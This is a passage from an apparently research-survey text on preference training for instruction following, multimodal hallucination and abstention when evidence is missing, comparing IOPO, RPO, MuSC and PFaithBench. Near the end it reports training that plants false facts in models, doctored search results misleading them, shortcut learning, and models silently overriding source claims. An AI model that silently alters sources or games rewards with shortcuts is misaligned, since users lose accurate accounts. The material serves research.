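With only the original pictures, the loss can compare responses but not images, and accuracy on HallusionBench fell by nine points. On MMVP, which has 150 pairs, DPO with the full data comes within one pair of the best result. On HallusionBench, DPO with the same data does worse than no training, and the choice of loss makes a difference of more than ten points. The better loss also includes a fine-tuning term, and no run in this comparison removes only the column term, which compares pictures for a fixed response, so the comparison can't separate that term's benefit from the benefit of the rest of the loss.

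The choice of starting model can matter more than all of this. Cui and colleagues also tested models from eleven earlier approaches to reducing hallucinations, including *mDPO* and IC-VCO. Most were built on older models. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B beat all eleven on HallusionBench and MMVP. But it hallucinated more often than eight of them on MMHalBench, so a stronger model did not by itself solve the problem these methods address.

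## Changing the instruction while the answer stays fixed

Many instructions contain several constraints, and a response can meet most of them and still fail. Suppose the shop asks its chatbot to summarize the refund policy in under 50 words, as three bullet points, with the deadline in bold and no mention of sale items. One response has 60 words but meets every other constraint. Another has 45 words but uses four bullet points, leaves the deadline in plain type and mentions sale items. Developers often label such pairs by counting the constraints each response meets, so the first response wins three to one. DPO then makes the 60-word response more likely and the 45-word response less likely, which is the opposite of what the shop wanted on length.

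The problem goes away if the preferred response meets every constraint, but such responses are hard to get. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, sampled five responses from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 5,000 requests. They could build a pair whose preferred response met every constraint for 59% of the requests with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of those with five or more. The alternative is to keep the response and change the instruction.

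### Two instructions and four combinations

Zhang and colleagues' method, input-output preference optimization (IOPO), trains a model on pairs of similar instructions, each with its own response. The instructions come from TRACE, a dataset they built by having Qwen2-72B-Instruct add constraints to simple public instructions, using a list of 26 kinds of constraint such as theme, tone, length and output format. The training set has 119,345 instructions with an average of 4.4 constraints each, and the test set has 1,042 with up to 15 each. The same model wrote and graded the responses, and only those with full marks stayed in the training set. People checked the test instructions but not the training ones.

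Each IOPO example starts with an instruction x₁ and a response y₁ that complies with it.

1. Qwen2-72B adds, deletes or revises some of the constraints so that y₁ no longer complies. This gives x₂. The choice among the three operations is random, with equal probabilities.
2. The model writes a response y₂ to x₂.
3. It grades y₂, and the researchers keep only responses with full marks. The model then checks whether the four combinations of instruction and response make sense.

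For example, x₁ might ask for under 50 words and x₂ for at least 100. The matched group is x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, and the mismatched group swaps the responses. IOPO applies the Bradley–Terry model to the total rewards of the two groups, which gives the double-difference loss, −log σ(D).

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. The table gives strict accuracy on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that code can check. A response counts as correct only if it meets every constraint in its prompt. The averages cover all eight reported scores, from IFEval, TRACE and two other benchmarks.

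| Training | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 58.5 | 74.3 | 61.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.3 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| DPO | 52.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| IOPO data, response comparisons only | 56.7 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| IOPO data, input comparisons only | 55.1 | 64.6 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 72.0 |

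IOPO beats DPO on IFEval by 7.2 and 6.7 points, but the two runs differ in their data as well as their loss. Zhang and colleagues made the rejected responses for DPO by prompting Qwen2-72B to write answers that complied less well than the originals. A model trained on these pairs might learn to recognize deliberately bad answers without using the instruction. The IOPO data rule out this shortcut because each response is preferred under one instruction and rejected under the other.

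The two ablations each use the IOPO data with part of its loss. Training with only input comparisons gives an average score 0.6 points lower than training with only response comparisons on Qwen2-7B, and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. Training with only input comparisons also beats ordinary DPO on both models, although the partition function does not cancel. Input comparisons therefore seem to be a better substitute for response comparisons here than in the image experiments of Deng and colleagues.

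At the same batch size, DPO needs twice as much GPU memory as supervised fine-tuning, and IOPO needs about four times as much. Training took 14.5 hours with fine-tuning, 26.3 with DPO and 34.3 with IOPO. A version of IOPO that uses less memory leaves out the combination of x₂ and y₂. It needs about 1.5 times as much memory as DPO and scores about half a point below full IOPO on average. Its loss always treats x₁ as the preferred instruction and x₂ as the rejected one.

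### What the joined loss adds

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing instructions helps a model perceive fine-grained constraints. To rule out extra training text as the explanation for IOPO's gains, they trained a second DPO baseline, DPO*, on the same number of tokens as IOPO. DPO* uses two pairs from each IOPO example, y₁ over y₂ under x₁ and y₂ over y₁ under x₂, which is the same setup as the run with response comparisons only. IOPO beats DPO* by an average of 1.5 points on Qwen2-7B and 1.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, which they attribute to "better constraint-aware modeling".

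The algebra makes that explanation doubtful. Let m₁ and m₂ be the ordinary DPO margins under the two instructions. The double difference is their sum, so the losses for one example are

L_IOPO = −log σ(m₁ + m₂)

L_DPO* = −log σ(m₁) − log σ(m₂)

Both losses use the same four implicit rewards. Comparing instructions adds nothing to IOPO that DPO* lacks, because the two input margins have the same sum as the two response margins. The losses differ only in whether they combine the margins before applying the sigmoid.

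Joining the margins does change how hard each one is pushed. The table shows the weight on raising each margin.

| m₁ and m₂ | DPO*: weights on m₁ and m₂ | IOPO: weight on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 and −1 | 0.05 and 0.73 | 0.12 |

When the two pairs have equal margins, IOPO's training step is the same as DPO's averaged over those pairs with β doubled, so its updates shrink sooner than DPO's would at the same β. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1, so some of IOPO's lead might disappear if DPO* used a β of 0.2.

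In the last row of the table, DPO* works mainly on the comparison that the model gets wrong. This is useful if the label is right, but IOPO does less damage if the label is wrong, and IOPO's data probably contain many doubtful labels. Suppose x₂ is x₁ plus a request for a numbered list. Since y₂ meets every constraint in x₂, it also meets every constraint in x₁, so both responses comply with x₁. One could still prefer y₁ under x₁ because x₁ doesn't include that request.

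Deletion causes the same problem under x₂. Qwen2-72B is prompted to delete constraints so that y₁ no longer complies, but a response that meets four separate requirements also meets any three of them. Only revision can produce two instructions with no correct response in common. The final check may remove some of the faulty examples, but additions and deletions make up about two-thirds of the attempted edits. On such data, IOPO can reduce its loss through the comparison where the responses really differ, which might explain its lead even if the model perceives constraints no better. A rerun on revised constraints alone, with β tuned for both losses, would test this explanation.

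The new data account for much of IOPO's advantage over the original DPO run. On IFEval, switching from DPO to DPO* adds 4.0 of the 7.2 points on Qwen2-7B and 6.4 of the 6.7 on Llama-3.1-8B. Joining the margins adds the other 3.2 points (about 17 prompts) on Qwen2-7B and 0.3 points (about 2 prompts) on Llama-3.1-8B. The joined loss did somewhat better with these data and settings, especially on Qwen2-7B, but we can't conclude that comparing instructions improved the perception of constraints, because DPO* makes the same comparisons implicitly.

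### Reversing the constraints that a response missed

Huang and colleagues start from responses the model has already written and change the instruction to fit them. In their method, Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), a language model judges each response against each constraint. For every constraint a response fails, RPO puts the opposite constraint into the instruction.

The 60-word summary of the refund policy fails only the length limit. If "under 50 words" becomes "at least 50 words", the summary meets all four constraints and the 45-word response meets none, compared with three and one before the change. RPO also makes the opposite pair. It keeps the length limit and reverses the other three constraints, so the 45-word response meets all four and the 60-word summary meets none.

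Together these make a symmetric pair of instructions, which differ on exactly those constraints where the two responses differ. The four combinations have the same structure as in IOPO, but nobody has to write a new response. RPO compares the responses under each instruction separately:

L_RPO = −log σ( r̂(x′, y⁺) − r̂(x′, y⁻) − γg )

Here x′ is the reversed instruction, g is the number of constraints on which the responses differ, and γ is 0.05. The last term makes the target margin wider when the responses differ on more constraints.

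Huang and colleagues tested RPO on SysBench, which measures how well a model follows a system prompt over five turns of conversation, and Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns.

| Model | SysBench: before | DPO | RPO | Multi-IF: before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
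| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

On Multi-IF, ordinary DPO has almost no effect on three of the four models, while RPO improves all four by about three points. RPO had more training data, since it can make about 20,000 pairs from the samples that give DPO 5,000. With 5,000 pairs each, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model still scores 3.7 points higher on SysBench with RPO than with DPO. When γ is zero, RPO becomes ordinary DPO on reversed instructions. With the full data, that version leads DPO by 2.9 points, nearly two-thirds of RPO's 4.6-point lead in the table. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reversed instructions rather than the change to the loss.

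Huang and colleagues also trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs, sorted by how many constraints the responses differed on. The model complied fully with 67.7% of SysBench instructions after training on pairs that differed on one constraint, 70.3% for two, and 69.9% for three or more. Pairs that differ on only one constraint are risky when the judge labelling them is fallible, because a single misjudgement can reverse the preference. It usually can't if the responses differ on three.

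The language model sometimes reverses a constraint badly. In an audit of 500 reversals, 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% had slight errors, 8.4% were unacceptable, and 2.4% came from constraints that have no opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls." One bad reversal turned a requirement to end with an exclamation mark into a requirement to end with a period, but a reply that ends with a question mark fails both. Another turned "at least one metaphor" into "a maximum of one metaphor", but a reply with exactly one metaphor satisfies both. Unacceptable reversals and constraints with no opposite make up 10.8% of the sample. If these faults occur independently, an instruction with three reversed constraints has a 29% chance of containing at least one.

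Altered constraints can also contradict each other. Adding "at least 100 words" to an instruction that already says "under 50 words" leaves no correct response. IOPO's data process requires a fully compliant y₂, so it should discard such cases, but only if the grader detects the conflict. RPO is better protected because, if the judgements and reversals are accurate, an existing response meets every constraint, so the constraints must be compatible. The reversed constraints can still be very strange. For example, one reversed instruction required the chatbot to keep the topic vague so that users would not understand the rating criteria.

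### When the old answer is still valid

Changing a constraint doesn't always make the old response wrong. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, sort changes by how the sets of valid responses before and after the change overlap. The following examples start from a request for at least five suggestions.

| Change | New constraint | Number of suggestions valid under both |
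|---|---|---|
| Tightened | at least 8 | 8 or more |
| Loosened | at least 2 | 5 or more |
| Partly overlapping | between 3 and 7 | 5 to 7 |
| Disjoint | fewer than 5 | none |

Li and colleagues have DeepSeek v3.1 make all four kinds of change, then sample responses from each region. A response with six suggestions can be preferred under both "at least 5" and "between 3 and 7", and is never rejected under either. A response with nine suggestions is preferred under the first and rejected under the second. The data can therefore teach a model when an answer may stay the same as well as when it must change. Li and colleagues classify IOPO as using only disjoint changes. IOPO is meant to do that, but its additions tighten the instruction and its deletions loosen it.

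Each pair still compares two responses to one instruction, so ordinary DPO can train on it. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B complied fully with 90.7% of 108 held-out IFEval prompts. It scored 82.9% when trained without the disjoint changes, and between 84.3% and 85.9% when trained without one of the other kinds. Disjoint changes seem to help most, but the gaps between the ablations are only one to three prompts. Removing a kind of change may also have reduced the amount of training data, which would lower the score by itself.

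DeepSeek writes separate checking code for each constraint to decide which responses are valid. In a test on 108 responses, this method accepted 66, all of which complied, and wrongly rejected 15. A language model that judged whole responses accepted 56, of which 4 did not comply, and wrongly rejected 29. False acceptances are worse for preference data because they put faulty responses on the preferred side. A false rejection mostly wastes a sample, unless the response is then used as the rejected half of a pair.

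Several other methods drop constraints instead of changing them. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes about 30% of an instruction's constraints and has the model answer both versions. The answer to the full instruction is preferred and the answer to the reduced one is rejected, with both scored under the full instruction. *CARL* (2026) builds DPO pairs for planning tasks in the same way. The reduced instruction never appears in the loss, and responses written for it are always rejected.

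A response written without a constraint may still satisfy it. For example, a chatbot given no length limit may still write a 45-word summary. *CARL* requires the preferred response to be valid, but its definition of the dataset does not require the rejected one to be invalid. *MuSC* discards pairs only if the two responses are identical, so some rejected responses probably satisfy the dropped constraint by accident.

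Even so, dropping constraints worked better in *MuSC* than replacing them with their opposites or with unrelated ones. The table shows how many instructions each model followed completely on CFBench, a test of multiple constraints.

| Rejected response written for | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 36% |
| Instruction with constraints dropped | 34% | 43% |
| Instruction with opposite constraints | 28% | 37% |
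| Instruction with unrelated constraints | 28% | 39% |

According to *MuSC*, this happens because a response to an opposite or unrelated constraint differs too much from the preferred one. Forgetting a constraint is also a mistake that models make, whereas few models write 200 words when asked for fewer than 50. Opposite constraints do succeed in RPO, but there the model wrote both responses while trying to follow the original instruction, and each response is preferred once. In *MuSC*, a response written for an opposite constraint is always rejected, so the model can learn to avoid an error it would seldom have made.

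*MuSC* also makes one comparison with the response fixed. For each word in the response, it measures the model's uncertainty under the full instruction and under the reduced one, then uses the ratio to set the word's weight in training. Replacing the ratio with the uncertainty under a single instruction lowered the Llama model's score from 34% to 28%.

### Constraints that code cannot check

Changes to word counts and list lengths are easy to make and verify, so the training data tend to contain many of them. Li and colleagues alter only constraints that code can check, and their gains are largest on tests of the same type. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after DPO on altered versions of 433 IFEval prompts.

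| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other IFEval prompts | 71.2 | 90.7 |
| IFBench, newer and harder checkable constraints | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| FollowBench, which includes style and situation | 50.9 | 55.4 |

The 4.5-point gain on FollowBench, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shows that some of the improvement carries over to constraints that code can't check, but it is less than a quarter of the gain on IFEval. The trained model complied with 90.7% of the original IFEval prompts and with 62.5% to 68.8% of altered ones, depending on the kind of change. Training had raised compliance by 19.5 points on the originals and by 8.7 to 17.6 points on the altered prompts, so the gap widened for every kind of change. Some of the gain on the originals therefore probably comes from familiarity with the way IFEval phrases its constraints.

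Dropping a constraint from an instruction can supply training labels even when no code can check whether a response meets that constraint. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) adds constraints to an instruction one at a time and trains a classifier to recognize whether a response meets a given constraint. The response written after the constraint was added is a positive example, and the response written just before is a negative one. If the constraint is to sound sympathetic, the negative label would be wrong whenever the model was sympathetic without being asked. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) also takes its labels from the instructions and reports gains on three benchmarks similar to its training data and five others. Its stated limitations include the limited variety of its constraints and the lack of tests on models as large as 72 billion parameters.

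The measured advantage of IOPO comes from Zhang and colleagues' own experiments on two models from 2024. Li and colleagues and RPO's developers discuss IOPO, but neither group ran it. Newer models leave less room for improvement on the easier tests. Qwen3-8B followed 89.4% of the held-out IFEval prompts before Li and colleagues trained it, and 89.1% or 89.8% afterwards, depending on the training set. On IFBench, it rose from 25.6% to 29.6% or 28.5%.

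## Changing the evidence: when to answer and when to abstain

A shop's refund policy can change in three ways that matter for training, and each calls for a different response to a customer who asks how long the refund period is.

| Edit to the 30-day policy | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Replace the answer: 30 becomes 14 | "14 days" |
| Remove the answer: the policy no longer gives a period | Abstention |
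| Add irrelevant text: delivery terms follow the policy | "30 days" |

Abstention means saying that the supplied context does not settle the question. The first two edits are relevant changes and the third is irrelevant. If training uses only one kind of edit, a model can do well by learning a shortcut. A model that repeats any number it finds in the document handles a replaced answer correctly, but when the refund period is removed, it may give the delivery time instead. A model that abstains whenever a document looks tampered with handles the removal correctly but fails on the other two edits.

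### The same question with and without its evidence

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the second edit with a benchmark called PFaithBench. Each item has a question, a context that supports the answer, and an insufficient context that does not. One question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient context mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient one removes "in Massachusetts in 1852" but keeps everything else, including the dates of four Supreme Court cases, any of which a model could wrongly give as the answer.

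For multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on facts from several passages, the researchers replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. For questions about a single passage, Qwen3-32B removed or blurred the answer, and two postgraduate students threw out rewrites that still supported it. A third group of questions comes from an older dataset, ConFiQA, which supplies a true passage and a passage with false facts for each question. Each of those passages also has a version without enough information to answer the question. The benchmark has 3,344 items.

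A language model then sorts every response into correct, wrong or abstention. With y₁ as the response to the sufficient context and y₀ as the response to the insufficient one, the main measures are

over-answering = P( y₀ is correct or wrong )

over-abstention = P( y₁ is an abstention )

strict accuracy = P( y₁ is correct and y₀ is an abstention )

A response counts as correct if it matches the reference answer, even when the context no longer supports that answer. Strict accuracy measures answering and abstaining jointly, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

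The prompt instructed every model to use only the supplied text and to respond "I don't know" if the text was insufficient. Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of 39 models still over-answer substantially more than they over-abstain, though their published averages put the number at 34. The 39 include twelve Qwen models twice, once with written reasoning on and once with it off. The table shows a few models' averages over the four parts of the benchmark.

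| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

Turning reasoning on increased over-answering in ten of the twelve Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, which usually scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The Qwen results fit this explanation, except for Qwen3.5-9B, which over-answered much less with reasoning on and had the best strict accuracy of all.

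Zhang and colleagues interpret a correct answer under the insufficient context as "internal knowledge leakage", meaning the model answered from memory. This conclusion is safer for the single-passage questions than for the multi-hop ones. In one of their later experiments, a Llama model learned to answer almost every question whatever the context. It was right on 12.7% of the insufficient single-passage items but on 52.8% of the multi-hop ones. Memory probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Some multi-hop questions ask for a comparison between two things, so a guess is right half the time, and replacing one passage at random can leave in place the passage that contains the answer.

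PFaithBench also tests the first edit, because each ConFiQA question comes with a true passage and a false one. Llama-3.3-70B gave the passage's answer 86.4% of the time when the passage was true and 34.5% when it was false. The best of the 39 models reached 54.2% on the false passages, with a prompt instructing it to use only the passage.

### One answer with two rewards

Zhang and colleagues next trained four small models to switch between answering and abstaining, with these rewards.

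| Response | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

So "1852" earns +1 with the first Massachusetts passage and −1 with the second. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same context and scores each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

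Suppose the model responds four times to each passage, answering "1852" three times and abstaining once. With the sufficient passage, each "1852" has an advantage of about +0.58 and the abstention has −1.73. With the insufficient passage, the signs reverse. Training therefore makes the same answer more likely in one context and less likely in the other. This contrast comes from the data and the reward. Each comparison is still between responses to the same context, so the partition function is not a problem.

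The researchers built the training set in three ways. In the paired version, the questions were a mix of multi-hop and single-passage, and each appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. In the other two versions, sufficient contexts came from one kind of question and insufficient contexts from the other. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Multi-hop: strict accuracy | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Single passage: strict accuracy | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
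|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.5 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-passage | 27.4 | 63.4 | 2.6 | 31.5 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient single-passage, insufficient multi-hop | 0.0 | 3.3 | 95.6 | 14.7 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Paired contexts | 61.0 | 18.1 | 10.6 | 75.3 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

The two mismatched versions let a model learn a shortcut. If all the multi-hop examples have sufficient evidence and all the single-passage examples lack it, the model can decide whether to answer by recognizing the kind of question. It could do this just by counting passages, since multi-hop contexts contain several. The middle rows show this behavior, and it reverses when the sources are swapped. The model that learned to abstain on multi-hop questions did so on 96.7% of those without evidence, so it would look like the best of the four if that were the only test.

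Once such a model abstains on every single-passage question, all the responses in a GRPO group earn +1 and every advantage is zero, so nothing in training pushes the model to check whether the passage contains the answer. In the paired data, the kind of question no longer predicts the reward.

The shortcut did more damage in some cases than in others. On multi-hop questions, Qwen3-4B started at 32.9% strict accuracy and reached 45.5% and 47.3% with the mismatched sets, so it learned something useful from them, but it reached 60.5% with paired data. Paired data gave the best strict accuracy for all four models on all four parts of the benchmark.

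Even with paired data, a model could learn to abstain when a passage shows signs of rewriting, because Qwen3-32B rewrote every insufficient context in the single-passage data and none of the sufficient ones. PFaithBench could not detect this shortcut, because the same process produced its test passages. One could check for it by having Qwen rewrite a sufficient passage without affecting the answer and seeing whether the trained model still answers.

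### How much of each

The share of training examples with sufficient evidence matters too. Zhang and colleagues tried five shares, and these are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the four parts of the benchmark.

| Share with sufficient evidence | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 16.3 | 15.7 | 52.8 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 62.2 |
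| 75% | 37.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| 100% | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The rewards explain much of this. Suppose a model can't tell whether a context is sufficient, thinks it is with probability s, and would be right with probability p if so. Answering earns sp − (1 − s) on average and abstaining earns 1 − 2s, so answering pays when

s > 2 / (3 + p)

With p = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.53. If a model is unsure whether the evidence is sufficient and falls back on the share of training examples where it was, the model should lean slightly towards abstaining when that share is 50% and clearly towards answering when it is 75%. Penalizing a wrong answer under sufficient evidence as much as an abstention would raise the threshold to 1/(1 + p), or 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also tried that reward and found the same overall pattern. An even split suited these rewards and this benchmark, but it may not suit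 a shop whose documents nearly always contain the answer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training leaves general ability intact, and most of their seven tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following support this. After paired training, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 33.4% to 38.0% on the mathematics test MATH500 and from 76.9% to 77.8% on the instruction-following test IFEval. But Qwen3-4B fell from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with about 12,000 questions, and chance is not a good explanation for a drop that large on so many questions. None of the seven tests measures recall of short factual answers, where a new habit of saying "I don't know" would do the most damage.

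Training on when to abstain only partly helped the model give the passage's answer when that answer had been replaced with a false one. After paired training, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer for 47.0% of the false ConFiQA passages, up from 29.6%, compared with 85.8% of the true ones. The training data contained no false passages.

### Passages with the facts changed

ConFiQA comes from an earlier attempt to train for this. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) chose facts about well-known people and places, which models would probably remember correctly, and had GPT-4 write passages containing them. They then replaced the key name with another of the same type. In one example, the changes make the footballer Bobby Moore an American citizen and Željko Komšić the US head of state. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. A "faithful" response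 uses the passage to reach Komšić, and a "stubborn" one uses real-world facts to reach Charles III.

At the time, newer models were often more likely to answer from memory when a passage contradicted it. On questions with a single changed fact, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer 61.5% of the time and GPT-4o only 12.1%. Bi and colleagues ran ordinary DPO with the altered passage in context, using the answer that followed the passage as the preferred response and the answer from memory as the rejected one. That raised Qwen2-7B from 24.0% to 74.3% and Llama-3-8B from 35.8% to 69.7%. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised them only to 24.8% and 36.9%. A carefully worded prompt got Qwen2-7B to 58.0% without further training, so a good part of the problem was that the original prompt didn't make clear whether to answer from the passage or from memory.

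These pairs vary the response, and they never include the original passage. In every pair, the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true. A model could therefore fit the data by always preferring the unfamiliar answer, and would then give it even when the passage is accurate. The tests with passages would not reveal this, since they also use altered facts. Adding each original passage with the label reversed would rule it out. The data also contain no passages with the answer removed, so training on them does not discourage a model from picking a name from the passage when no name there answers the question.

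*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the data needed to build symmetric pairs. Each of its 99,094 questions comes with an original passage and its answer, and an altered passage and its new answer. A program finds the answer in the original passage, checks that it is a name, date or number, and replaces it throughout with another of the same type from a list of 76,953. This worked for 56.7% of the original questions. Most failures occurred because the software did not recognize the answer as a name, date or number, so the data are of little use for teaching a model to follow a changed explanation or a changed yes-or-no answer.

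Ju and colleagues report a perfect score in a check of 200 samples, but the check covered only whether the replacement had happened and the length was reasonable, not whether the result made sense. One altered passage says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. In another of the three published examples, the new answer is Sri Lanka but the quoted passage still names the Maldives, so either the example or the data contains a mistake. An AI agent did the research, from the idea to the first draft, under human supervision. Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the data, so its effect is unknown.

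A better check is whether the answer depends on the edit. In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) use an altered passage only if a large "teacher" model gives the intended new answer and the altered passage makes that answer more predictable. If the teacher would have given the answer anyway, the example teaches nothing about reading. They then train small models to imitate the teacher on both the original passages and the altered ones that pass. With 32 pairs, T5 models averaged 8.8 points higher on the TriviaQA benchmark than with original passages alone.

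### Hiding the evidence in a picture

Images allow a control that PFaithBench's training data lack. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of each picture. The first is complete. In the second, a mask hides the region needed to answer the question, such as the writing on a shirt when the question asks what the shirt says, so the correct response is "unknown". In the third, masks hide only irrelevant regions, so the original answer is still correct. The third version is the control, because a model that responded "unknown" to every masked picture would get it wrong.

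To make the masks, a vision-language model lists the things the question is about, an object detector finds them in the picture, and every matching region counts as evidence. Xu and colleagues produced about 100,000 pictures this way and used them to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. The model also had to draw boxes around the evidence for its answer.

When the evidence is hidden, the reward for a response ŷ is

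- a bonus if ŷ is "unknown"
- a penalty if ŷ is a wrong guess
- that penalty plus a larger one if ŷ is the correct answer

The correct answer thus receives the heaviest penalty, presumably because a model that gets it right without the evidence is relying on what is usual, as when it calls a hidden banana yellow. But if the detector makes a mistake and the mask misses part of the writing on the shirt, a model that reads it receives the same penalty for doing exactly what it should. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors make occasional errors.

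On a test set where people had marked the evidence, the trained model abstained 64.1% of the time when a mask covered that evidence. GRIT and DeepEyes, two other models trained to reason with image regions, abstained 46.1% and 33.1% of the time. The trained model still answered more than a third of the questions with masked evidence.

It also improved on ordinary questions, rising from 67.0% to 72.1% on VQAv2 and from 53.2% to 63.9% on GQA, though it is harder to say how much of that comes from the masks. On questions about documents, Xu and colleagues credit the masked pictures with a gain of 32.4 points over fine-tuning without them. But the model scored 92.0% on that test before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on complete pictures cut the score to 51.9%, and adding the masked ones raised it to 84.3%. Only the full method, at 94.0%, beat the original model. The last step of that method added the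 rewards for masked pictures and for well-placed boxes at the same time, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

### A reward that holds the response fixed

All the training so far changes the context in which a model's responses compete, or gives it examples to imitate. None of it scores one response under two contexts. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, do. They work on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system supplies documents and the model answers from them. Each training question comes with a set of documents D, and labels show which ones support the answer. The reward starts from the difference

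E(y) = log π(y | q, D) − log π(y | q, D without d)

where q is the question and d is the supporting document whose removal makes response y least likely. If a chatbot gives "30 days" a probability of 0.8 with the refund policy among its documents and 0.1 without it, E is log 8, or about 2.1. This is the margin of an input-varied pair with no reference model.

Long responses would accumulate larger differences, so Tan and colleagues divide E by the square root of the response's length. They count anything below a threshold as zero, then rescale the scores within each group of sampled responses so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Finally, they multiply by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is not, because E measures only how much the response depends on the document. Without this step, a response that accurately repeats an error in the document would score well. They call such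 responses "faithfully wrong".

Models trained with E beat comparable ones by more than three points in every comparison on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to prevent models from answering from memory. However, E is small for a correct, well-supported answer if the model can also produce it without the document. If all the responses in a group are correct, the rescaling gives the one with the smallest E a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer.

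| Source | What competes during training |
|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Sampled responses, each scored by its own probability with and without a document |
| Zhang and colleagues | Responses to one context, with a reward that depends on whether the evidence is there |
| Xu and colleagues | Responses to one picture, with a reward that depends on what the mask hides |
| Bi and colleagues | Two responses to one altered passage |
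| Kehelella and Dutta | Nothing: the model imitates a teacher on original and altered passages |
| Ju and colleagues | Nothing yet: the dataset could supply either kind of pair |

### Does following the document mean repeating falsehoods?

Bi and colleagues reward a model for saying that Bobby Moore was American. Training on thousands of such examples could make a model less truthful in two ways. The model might absorb the false facts and repeat them when no document is present, or it might learn to accept any document it is given.

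Training a model on falsehoods can plant them. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied eight models trained on false content, and these models gave the planted answer to a direct question 95.8% to 100% of the time. The effect on decisions was smaller: in a card game that depended on the same facts, planted choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on matched true content.

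Bi and colleagues' training differs because it favors the false answer only when the prompt includes a passage that supports it. They tested their models without any passage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and no score moved by more than 2.2 points. This is somewhat reassuring, but TruthfulQA doesn't test the facts that the passages changed, such as Moore's citizenship. Asking the trained models about those facts without a passage would be a more direct test. Including the true passages in training should also help.

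The second danger is that a model that relies more on its sources will be easier to mislead with a false one, even if it never trained on false sources. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included search queries and their results, which the researchers had not falsified. These models answered more questions correctly than comparable models when they could search, but fewer when they could not. Their preferences also shifted further toward the wrong answer when a search result was doctored, for example to change Einstein's birth year from 1879 to 1889.

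The opposite fault is harmful too. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that as models become more capable and more aligned, they increasingly override false or harmful claims in a source without saying so, and it attributes this to the training after pretraining. Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of a witness statement that contains a wrong date. If the model silently corrects the date, the summary is false, and the lawyer may never learn of the witness's mistake.

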